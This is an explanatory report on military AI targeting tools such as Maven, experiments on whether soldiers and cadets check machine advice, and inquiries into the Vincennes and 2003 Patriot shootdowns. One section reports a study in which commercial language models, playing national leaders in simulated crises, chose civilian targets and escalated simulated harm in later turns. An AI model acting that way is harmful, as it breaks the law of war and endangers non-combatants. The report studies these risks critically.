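In April 2026, the Army's I Corps held Operation Courage Lethality, which linked units in five American states and Australia. Soldiers fought a simulated battle across the South China Sea with live data, according to Lacdan (2026), in *LANPAC 2026*, and some units fired real rockets at ranges in Idaho and Washington. Captain Ian Douglas, the corps' deputy chief of air and missile defence, said that better integration had cut engagement times, measured from detection to decision, to about seven seconds, as reported by Marshall (2026), in *I Corps validates multi-domain fires during Operation Courage Lethality*.

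Douglas's seven-second figure referred to defending a base against air attack. Speed matters there because a drone flying at 40 metres a second covers 280 metres in that time, and missiles also require a fast response. The figure is not evidence that a staff could or should decide about a building or a convoy in seven seconds. Douglas did not say how long the process took before, or how many friendly or civilian aircraft the system mistook for threats.

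Other exercises produced no published timings. V Corps used Maven in a simulated defence of NATO's eastern flank in March 2026 and credited it with faster decisions. *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026) quotes V Corps officer Major Jeffrey Wilson warning that AI tools that do not match how a unit works may give inconsistent or unusable outputs. The Department of War reported that troops in the Scarlet Dragon exercise of December 2025 shared targeting data through Maven while testing drones. Breaking Defense's *Army's Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows* (2026) reports that soldiers were still trying different routes for the data the following spring to find out which were reliable. Reliability matters because the time that the software saves is lost when a connection fails.

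### How accurate is Maven?

The best-known accuracy figures are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats them, reporting that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Airwars adds that Maven is hindered by snow, dense foliage, decoys and deserts where the weather can suddenly change the landscape.

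These figures are now out of date. Image recognition has improved since then, and CSIS reports that by all accounts Maven has too, but there seem to be no newer public percentages. MeriTalk reports that the NGA has accredited two image-analysis models under a scheme that covers accuracy and reliability, so someone has presumably measured both qualities. When Whitworth described the agency's progress that year to The Cipher Brief, he judged it by how quickly the models produced detections, and said the delay had improved by 80 per cent.

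The old percentages are also hard to interpret. Overlooking a tank and labelling a tractor as a tank are both errors, but only the second might cause a wrongful strike. Analysts were supposed to reject bad labels, so 60 per cent accuracy does not mean that 40 per cent of strikes were wrong. If Maven drew 1,000 boxes, 400 of them wrong, and analysts caught 84 per cent of the errors, 64 wrong labels would remain. A model that was 95 per cent accurate would leave eight, provided that analysts kept checking as carefully once errors became rare.

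An earlier case suggests that the software's confidence scores are a poor substitute for that checking. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, but its confidence score was 90 per cent. A commander who required 85 per cent confidence would have accepted its mistakes. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the errors on training with the wrong data.

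### What exercises leave out

Opponents in exercises rarely hide as well as real ones. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds semi-autonomous drones, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. A practice range also has few of the features that lead to wrongful strikes, such as a clinic in a former barracks or families on a road at night. An outdated record can lead to a wrongful strike in an exercise only if the organisers plant one and put something civilian at the address.

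The published results cover speed, staff numbers and, in the DASH trials, the quality of the plans, but they do not show that faster staffs win. Testing that would require repeated battles between a headquarters with the software and an equally good one without it. Saving time at one step may also just shift the delay to another. After Maven had helped American forces strike thousands of targets in Iran, Stanley said that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan around its stock of munitions.

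In an exercise, unlike in war, the organisers know what every target really is. They could therefore record each wrong label, whether anyone caught it and how long that took. Apart from the DASH trials, which counted unusable plans, the published results include no such data.

Such a count matters more as the volume grows. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. At 1,000 targets, the 20 analysts in the earlier example had 14.4 minutes for each; at 5,000, they would have less than three. Manson also described an Army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first but later clicked "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the system had selected those targets. An exercise that recorded only times would not have revealed this problem.

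## Experiments and surveys: do people check machine advice?

One anecdote cannot show whether the artillery targeter who clicked "accept" again and again was typical. Experiments can provide better evidence because researchers know the right answer and can give wrong advice on purpose. In recent experiments in three countries, soldiers and cadets followed machines less readily than many critics of military AI expected, but it is harder to tell whether they checked the machines' advice.

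### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Kahn and colleagues ran the most direct test in May 2025 at West Point, which trains many US Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a required international relations course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022. The civilians were all 25 or younger and had some university education.

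Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had to decide whether each one belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They could tell from three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether they had been right. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and part of the aircraft was hidden. Enough remained visible in the five easier rounds to work out the answer, but a whole feature could be hidden in the five harder ones.

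After answering, the participant received advice from a supposed team member and could keep or change the answer. Kahn and colleagues randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right, which made eight combinations. In a ninth condition, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

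The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, because only there could a careful participant see that the advice was wrong.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
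| Predicted rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

### Percentages of what?

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent rates look low partly because they include rounds in which the advice was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The advice was wrong in about half the rounds, and counting only those roughly doubles the rates. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression on only the wrong-advice rounds, adjusting for several differences between participants. The predicted rates of following the AI were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

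Even these figures probably understate how persuasive the advice was, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer that the AI then gave, so they had nothing to change. If first answers were right as often as during practice (77 per cent for cadets and 52 per cent for civilians), cadets gave up a right answer in about 11 per cent of the cases in which the AI contradicted it, and civilians in about 35 per cent. Participants had only ten seconds to look, so fewer first answers may have been right, which would raise both figures.

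The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to use, because most of the 229 recorded rejections were probably cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. Only about half of the 516 rounds had right advice, so if all 229 were real rejections, cadets turned down nearly nine in ten pieces of good advice. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their totals are about twice as large as that selection would give. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which makes about 524 rounds before any selection.

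So the 44.4 per cent seems to include many people who agreed with the machine. It does not show that cadets reject good advice nearly half the time, nor can it support the paper's conclusion that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. A cleaner measure would be useful because rejecting correct advice from a machine can also kill people, as they argue from the case of the cruiser USS Vincennes.

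### Why the cadets did better

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI explains the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Their regression casts some doubt on the role of AI training, because neither participants' background in AI nor their attitude to it predicted who would follow wrong advice. Being at West Point was associated with about 60 per cent lower odds of doing so.

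The practice scores suggest another explanation. Guessing between the two possible answers would be right half the time, so the civilians' 52 per cent means that many of them had not understood the task or were not trying. People who have just learned that they are guessing have little reason to insist on their own answer. On average, they would lose nothing by deferring to an adviser that is right half the time, whereas a cadet who always deferred would have fallen from 77 per cent to 50. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

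The two groups also answered three years apart, and chatbots became common during that time. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is convincing, but the second is weaker because people may have picked up new habits of trusting or doubting machines without learning much about how they work. The regression adjusts for age and sex but not for nationality or the year of the survey.

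Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. They changed them about as often for an AI adviser as for a human one (6.5 against 6.1 per cent). Civilians did not clearly distinguish between advisers on either basis. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high for both groups, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves.

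In this experiment, the description of an adviser's testing was no guide to its accuracy, because both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often. It is sensible to ask how well a system has been tested before relying on it, but the cadets were responding to a claim they could not check. Such a claim can be badly wrong, as the Air Force found with its overconfident targeting system in 2021.

The experiment also made checking easier than it would be at a headquarters, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice and could compare the two. In Maven, the yellow box is usually on the image when the analyst first looks. An army could copy the experiment by hiding the box until the analyst has recorded a judgement. This would add some seconds to each image, but it would also let the army keep a running count of how often analysts and the software disagree.

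Participants also had the evidence needed for a check on their screens, along with a guide to the features, whereas the commander at the river might have to wait ten minutes for a patrol. No enemy punished participants for taking time over their final answer, so the experiment cannot show how much less people would check if delay put them at risk of being shelled. It also measured only errors of commission (following wrong advice), although errors of omission (missing what the machine did not flag) may be just as common in practice.

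### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from a much larger study. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023; final journal version 2024) gave the aircraft exercise to about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to trust it about the right amount.

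They scored everyone's knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted chance that someone would change an answer after hearing from the AI was 20 per cent at the bottom of the scale, rose to 25 per cent, and then fell to 16 per cent at the top.

The curve has the expected shape, but there are few people at its expert end. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The curve also counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A novice who corrects a mistake after good advice counts the same as one who abandons a right answer, so the curve describes reliance on AI more than bias.

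A smaller comparison in the appendix is more useful because it takes accuracy into account. Among participants who had done badly in practice, about half of the relevant changes by those with the least AI background were corrections and half were new mistakes. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent were corrections. This is better evidence that knowing about AI helps people tell good advice from bad, although it covers only some of the participants and AI background was not randomly assigned.

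Self-confidence also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. People who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to whether this one had been tested, while those who trusted AI more than average relied more on the well-tested version.

Participants in the study also changed their answers about three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when they had less time and saw less of the aircraft. Because both conditions changed at once, the study doesn't show how much of the effect was due to time pressure. Participants also lost only three seconds, which is mild pressure compared with what a command post faces once the enemy has found it.

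### When the aid is usually right

Experiments on command tasks began well before the current systems. In a 2004 paper on decision aids for time-critical work, the engineer and former Navy pilot Mary Cummings warned that people tend to stop looking for contrary evidence once a computer offers a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. She therefore advised against high levels of automation in military command, where conditions change quickly and no aid is perfectly reliable.

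Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman tested the trade-off in 2007 with 18 people in a simulated targeting task. Some versions of the software only organised the information, and others recommended what to do. People decided faster with the software than without it when it was right, but were less accurate when it was wrong. If the software was usually reliable, its rare errors reduced accuracy more in the versions that made recommendations. Rovira and colleagues concluded that designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations should let users inspect the raw data.

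Eighteen people is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense. A recommendation saves time by letting the user skip the analysis, but without that analysis the user has no way to spot an error. This gives some support to Wood, Robbins and colleagues, who worry that recommending a target is more dangerous than processing intelligence about it.

More reliable software may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The earlier calculation about Maven, in which a more accurate model cut the wrong labels that got past analysts from 64 to eight, assumed that the analysts stayed as careful as before.

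Suppose they did not, and the better model made them so complacent that they caught nothing. All 50 errors in its 1,000 boxes would get through, which is still fewer than 64. So for a fixed number of targets, a large gain in accuracy can outweigh even a complete failure to catch errors. But armies have not kept the number of targets fixed. If the headquarters used the better model to process 5,000 boxes instead of 1,000, 250 errors would get through.

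Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, in which the most effective remedies were designs that made users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Independent verification often takes as much time as the software has saved. Explanations take only seconds to read, but the review found that those that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

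### Soldiers who discount the machine

The largest military study took place in Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

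These participants were much closer to the people who approve real strikes than students or online volunteers are, and the result counts against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to machines. Shereshevsky cautions that it is one study with clear limitations. A preference for human intelligence also does not show that officers check the software's advice. An officer can approve fewer of its targets out of general unease, without examining any of them, and may reject sound ones.

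The abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) presents extra detail as a way to reduce algorithm aversion and encourage more thoughtful evaluation. But the details came from the system the participants were supposed to evaluate. A reader who recalled working with intelligence analysts commented under Schneier's post that people who see a machine's inputs cannot tell whether it has left some out. An officer shown three supporting reports may notice that one is weak, but seeing them does not help if the system left out a fourth report that would have revealed that a family had moved in.

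Another reader wondered whether the soldiers behaved more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them. They may have, and they also weren't tired from approving targets all day. According to another comment summarising the paper's tables, participants who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If so, approval rates from a calm experiment could be a poor guide to approval rates in the weeks after a massacre.

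Shereshevsky considers the number of targets a greater danger than blind trust. In his illustration, people working without AI might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while a system could generate 50 a day. Even if officers checked every one conscientiously, an army could now attack every lawful target, which it previously lacked the capacity to do. Checks on accuracy cannot prevent this. The argument is theoretical and not a finding of the experiment.

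In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues studied a decision with less time to think. They tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a reconnaissance team and watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds. In one set of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. The rules allowed the gunner to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

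Some clips had no labels. Others had correct or incorrect boxes and captions like those of a real object-recognition program. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision.

No one was measurably misled by the wrong labels or helped by the right ones. Yet trainees needed help. In the cabin clips, they were much less likely to make the right decision when the stranger held a camera, meaning they shot people they should have spared. A caption that correctly identified the camera should have helped them.

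The experiment was also too small to rule out moderate effects. For the sharper footage of the cabin, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but the margin of error ran from a fall of a third in the odds of a right decision to a rise of half. Dobos and colleagues had also told the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore every label. Such a warning is easy to give and might reduce automation bias, but it may do so by leading people to ignore correct labels too, which would make the software useless.

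Dobos and colleagues suspect that people preferred what they could see themselves. This would fit the aircraft exercise, in which people who were good at the task changed their answers less. It would also limit how far both experiments apply to large-scale targeting, where an analyst who receives a name, an address and a score may have no view of the target to compare with the machine's version.

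### What officers say they would trust

Surveys cover people who are more senior, but they measure what people say rather than what they do. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The services choose many of their generals and admirals from this pool of officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) defines trust as a decision to use a technology in the belief that it will perform as expected.

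Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system in a war against a major power and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Lushenko randomly varied nine characteristics of the system, such as its precision, its purpose and who oversaw it. Researchers can use this method to estimate how much each characteristic affects trust without asking the officers directly, which is useful because people often misjudge their own reasons.

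Officers trusted a system more if it was precise, supervised by a human and used for a non-lethal task such as collecting intelligence. They also favoured systems that limited civilian deaths, protected American troops and contributed to the mission. International oversight raised their trust, even when the description mentioned that rivals were adopting similar weapons. One officer wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from any strike system with no human to hold accountable.

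*Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's shorter account of the survey for the Modern War Institute, reports nearly 100 usable responses and says that they do not represent the US military as a whole. The officers gave more than 800 ratings in total, which helps with comparing the characteristics but does not make the sample of officers any larger.

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did, and they were more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets if it contributed a great deal to the mission. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, examines this younger group and questions the common assumption that junior personnel will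 simply trust AI.

This result is compatible with the West Point experiment, even though the cadets there were wary of the machine. Someone can accept an inaccurate system in principle and still look closely at a particular aircraft. The cadets were also enthusiastic about AI in general but doubted that it was more accurate than people, so an opinion survey would have been a poor way to predict how often they would follow bad advice.

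Lushenko did not ask the officers how they would check a target or how much delay they would accept to do it. Human supervision raised their trust, but supervision improves results only if the supervisor adds something. Lushenko cites research in which teams of people and AI performed worse than the better of the two alone. A staff could produce that result by overruling the machine's correct advice and following its wrong advice.

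### Testing the adviser

How much checking people need to do depends on what the software proposes. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, published in October 2025, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute tested three language models that were already on the market, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. The models acted as the leaders of countries in 90 simulated crises set in three regions of the world, choosing their actions turn by turn.

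All three models chose civilian targets, which breaks the rule in the law of war that attackers must distinguish civilian objects from military ones. The breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini-2.5's average of 0.90. Drinkall also gave actions a simulated casualty value, an estimate of the harm to non-combatants. The average value of the models' choices rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones.

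These numbers are not estimates of what a military system would do today, and Drinkall presents the work only as a proof of concept. All three models are now old, and Drinkall used the commercial versions, without the extra training or restrictions that an armed force might add. The models also had to choose from a list of actions that included unlawful ones, and no officer could refuse.

The rise in the later turns still matters for how armies test such software. Many tests of language models involve only one plan for one situation, and a trial designed that way would miss a tendency that appears only after several rounds of fighting. An officer who found the early proposals restrained might check less carefully just as the later ones became more harmful.

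The gap between the models also matters when a contractor replaces one language model with another, because the officer's sense of which proposals need checking may be out of date even though the screen looks the same.

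## Accident inquiries before modern AI: the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an aircraft that posed no threat because they believed they were facing an attack. Crews of the US Army's Patriot missile batteries made the same mistake in 2003. The Vincennes officers acted on mistaken reports from their colleagues, although the ship's computers held the correct data, while the Patriot crews acted on incorrect information from their computers.

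### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Bandar Abbas was a joint military and civilian airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The ship's combat system, Aegis, could track many aircraft at once and guide missiles towards them. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs what followed from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

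| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | A new track 47 nautical miles away | An operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away, climbing past 6,000 feet | A supervisor reported a military code linked to F-14s |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship reported an F-14 and planned to fire at 20 miles; one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
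| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain held fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,000 feet | An operator began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, almost 13,000 feet, still climbing | The captain fired two missiles |

The missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the Vincennes, seven minutes and eight seconds after the ship's radar first detected it. All 290 people on board died. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible air threat, and he was focused on the gunboats for most of that time. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment off the desks.

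The mistaken report of an F-14 began with the misuse of an identification friend or foe (IFF) readout. IFF sends radio queries, which aircraft answer with a code. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, but Mode II is military. Flight 655 sent the same Mode III code throughout. The supervisor selected the airliner on the screen as it took off, but the readout's listening point had to be moved separately by hand and was still set to the airfield. The readout probably picked up a Mode II signal from a military aircraft on the ground, which carried unusually far in that day's atmospheric conditions. The supervisor had also checked the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late.

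Another crew member then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen that Rogers was using, based on a colleague's spoken report. That screen couldn't show altitude as it changed. The altitude readings, which might have cast doubt on the report, appeared only on smaller consoles.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the reporting operator's console showed the aircraft climbing. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the operator might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts evidence to fit what he expects. Three others in the room also believed the aircraft was descending, but it is not clear that they reached this view independently.

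Rogers's main adviser on air defence passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him. He later testified that he had no reason to doubt the people who made them. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identifies the adviser as Commander Lustig.

Rogers cautiously waited until the aircraft was 10 miles away instead of firing at 20, which gave him about another minute and a half. The reports that the aircraft was descending came in during that time, but nobody used it to check the altitude.

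### What the Navy's inquiry blamed

Fogarty found that Aegis had worked excellently, and wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Fogarty attributed the false reports mainly to stress and fixation on the task. He concluded that Rogers had acted prudently given what he was told, and recommended no punishment for anyone. He also held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly so close to a battle.

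Rogers's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal and issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship, had not answered repeated warnings and could have attacked from 13,000 feet. The defence secretary withdrew the censure on Crowe's advice.

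A look at the console would have taken about two seconds, in which the aircraft would have flown a fifth of a mile. Even if Crowe was right, a small chance of changing Rogers's mind would have justified that delay, because 290 lives were at stake.

These officers were judging their own forces, and the published report omits most of the rules of engagement, so outsiders cannot fully check the finding that Rogers complied with them. The evidence against the crew's account is stronger, because it comes from the ship's tapes, and testimony from aboard another warship, USS Sides, supports it.

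### Did the crew reject the machine?

In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The 1988 report supports only part of that account. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this remained a human judgment. The system showed a steady climb and a Mode III code, which were consistent with an airliner but did not prove that it was one, since Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III. The crew assigned both the "unknown-assumed enemy" and "F-14" labels.

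Aegis did not identify the aircraft, so the crew had no identification to reject. They did disregard its correct data, but mostly by not looking at it, and there is little sign that they distrusted it. Their first mistake was to believe a false Mode II code on another machine's readout. Training sailors to trust their instruments more might have corrected the altitude error, but it could also have made them more confident in the false code.

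The Sides, 18 miles away, could have provided a better check. Its captain had judged the aircraft harmless, partly because of its course and because no radar signals were coming from it, and some of his crew thought it was an airliner. The Vincennes had just been ordered to take command of the Sides, so Rogers could have asked for its assessment. Instead, the Vincennes reported an F-14 to the admiral in charge of the task force, who agreed to the engagement but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. His staff had no independent data and no time to get any, so his approval added no information about the aircraft.

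### Two aircraft over Iraq

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. This is the difference between levels 5 and 6 on Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's automation scale.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that its firing logic came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded skies where an object is much easier to misidentify. He also uses Boyd's four steps to describe Patriot's decisions. The radar detects and classifies an object, and people are supposed to orient themselves by adding outside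 information before anyone decides to fire.

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists a chain of causes:

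- The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, because they covered types from all over the world and not just those Iraq was likely to have.
- The Tornado's IFF did not respond, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

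The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules. These findings are compatible, because the British board thought the rules were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft.

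The British figure for how long the crew had is about a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at under ten seconds. The two figures may cover different intervals. The crew might have had time to make a radio call in a minute, but they could barely have asked a question in ten seconds.

After this loss, commanders tried to create time to check targets again before firing. They kept the launchers on standby so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing. Then radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot. The safeguard depended on the officer remembering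 that readying the launchers in automatic mode would let them fire.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also looked beyond the crews and found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators learned to trust the software. This approach would suit defense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

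American Patriot units fired on 11 targets, two of which (18 per cent) were friendly. Yet they shot down a friendly aircraft on only about one sortie in 20,500. When real enemies are rare, friendly targets can therefore make up a large share of firings even if the error rate per sortie looks negligible.

The same arithmetic applies to software that searches for targets on the ground. Suppose it examines 100,000 buildings in a city, and the enemy uses 50 of them. If it finds 45 of those 50 and mislabels only one in a thousand of the other buildings, it will recommend about 145 buildings, and about 100 of them will be wrong.

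The board wrote that the encrypted IFF had already performed badly in many exercises. Tests had also shown that Patriot misclassified objects, but Hawley found that this was never included in operator training. The Army's inquiry criticised that training for relying on "rote drills". Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the operators' task as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

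*Machine Failing* (2024) traces such accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software, and its case studies include both the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot losses. It also describes an earlier Patriot failure, in which the system lost precision because it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about this fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long. This explanation largely complements Hawley's, since a crew can hardly know when to doubt a machine if the people who know its faults do not tell them.

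### The same questions for each case

| | Vincennes | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held better information | Operators with altitude on their consoles; the Sides | Headquarters and other units with a wider air picture | Not clear, though the Army board found enough evidence to stop the missile |
| Possible check | Read the altitude, ask the Sides | Wait for the path to change, ask through the neighbouring battery | Compare the track with other sensors before readying the launchers |
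| Time needed | Seconds for the console, perhaps half a minute for the radio | Possibly most of the available minute | Unknown |
| Why nobody made it in time | Trust in colleagues, a gun battle | Training to fire early, poor communications | The order to prepare caused the launch |

The times for the radio calls are rough estimates. On the Vincennes, the doubtful claim came from a person, so the radar altitude on the consoles was independent evidence against which to check it. The airliner's transponder also reported that it was climbing. On the Patriot screen, the false classification came from the machine, so the crew needed evidence from elsewhere, but the missing codes and equipment had cut them off from much of it.

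Lack of time explains only part of these failures. The Patriot crews may have been too rushed for any check that required a conversation, but Lustig had time to look at a console. He did not look because he trusted people he had worked with.

### Patriot and Aegis practice compared

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, compares how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis. It describes the Army's practice as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human. Its main conclusion is that organisations can use similar technology very differently, depending on their doctrine, training and certification, and that any of these can introduce automation bias. It recommends reviewing these policies whenever the technology changes.

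The Patriot record supports that recommendation. Hawley describes how the operator's job gradually changed from controlling the system to supervising it, while training stayed much the same. He also found that the human performance documents specialists wrote for Patriot did not mention the Vincennes, although the two systems shared many features.

The comparison is weaker evidence that the Navy's approach is safer. According to the study, accidents remain possible under that approach, especially when people are under stress, and the Vincennes killed far more people than the Patriot errors did. A handful of accidents 15 years apart also cannot show how often either approach prevents a mistake.

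The Army nevertheless borrowed from the Navy when it tested a coordination centre for Patriot similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. It no longer considered two people in a van enough. More people can bring more information to a decision, but a room full of people on the Vincennes did not prevent the ship from shooting down an airliner. During the 2006 test of the Patriot centre, Hawley's team still saw friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003.

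*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American policy group ARI, argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. The altitude missing from Rogers's screen fits this argument, because operators could not repair that design fault during a battle. But the Army could have loaded the codes and changed the training without redesigning Patriot, so a design review before purchase would not have removed the need for checks in the field.

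### What carries over to targeting software

The main difference is how dangerous it is to wait. Rogers feared that his ship would be hit, and an Iraqi aircraft had struck USS Stark by mistake the year before. In 2003 Patriot stopped at least eight of the nine missiles it engaged, so people might have died if a rule had made crews hesitate every time. A staff choosing buildings from a list seldom has to decide so quickly.

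The two errors would also need different checks. A radar measures altitude directly, so reading the right number could have exposed the error on the Vincennes, but no amount of care in reading a screen would have shown that the embassy address in Belgrade was outdated.

The inquiries also do not show how people behave when they approve hundreds of targets. The Vincennes and Patriot crews faced a sudden, frightening event, whereas a targeting staff may make the same decision all day. Laboratory research on automation bias is more relevant to that problem, although few experiments last long enough for participants to become bored.

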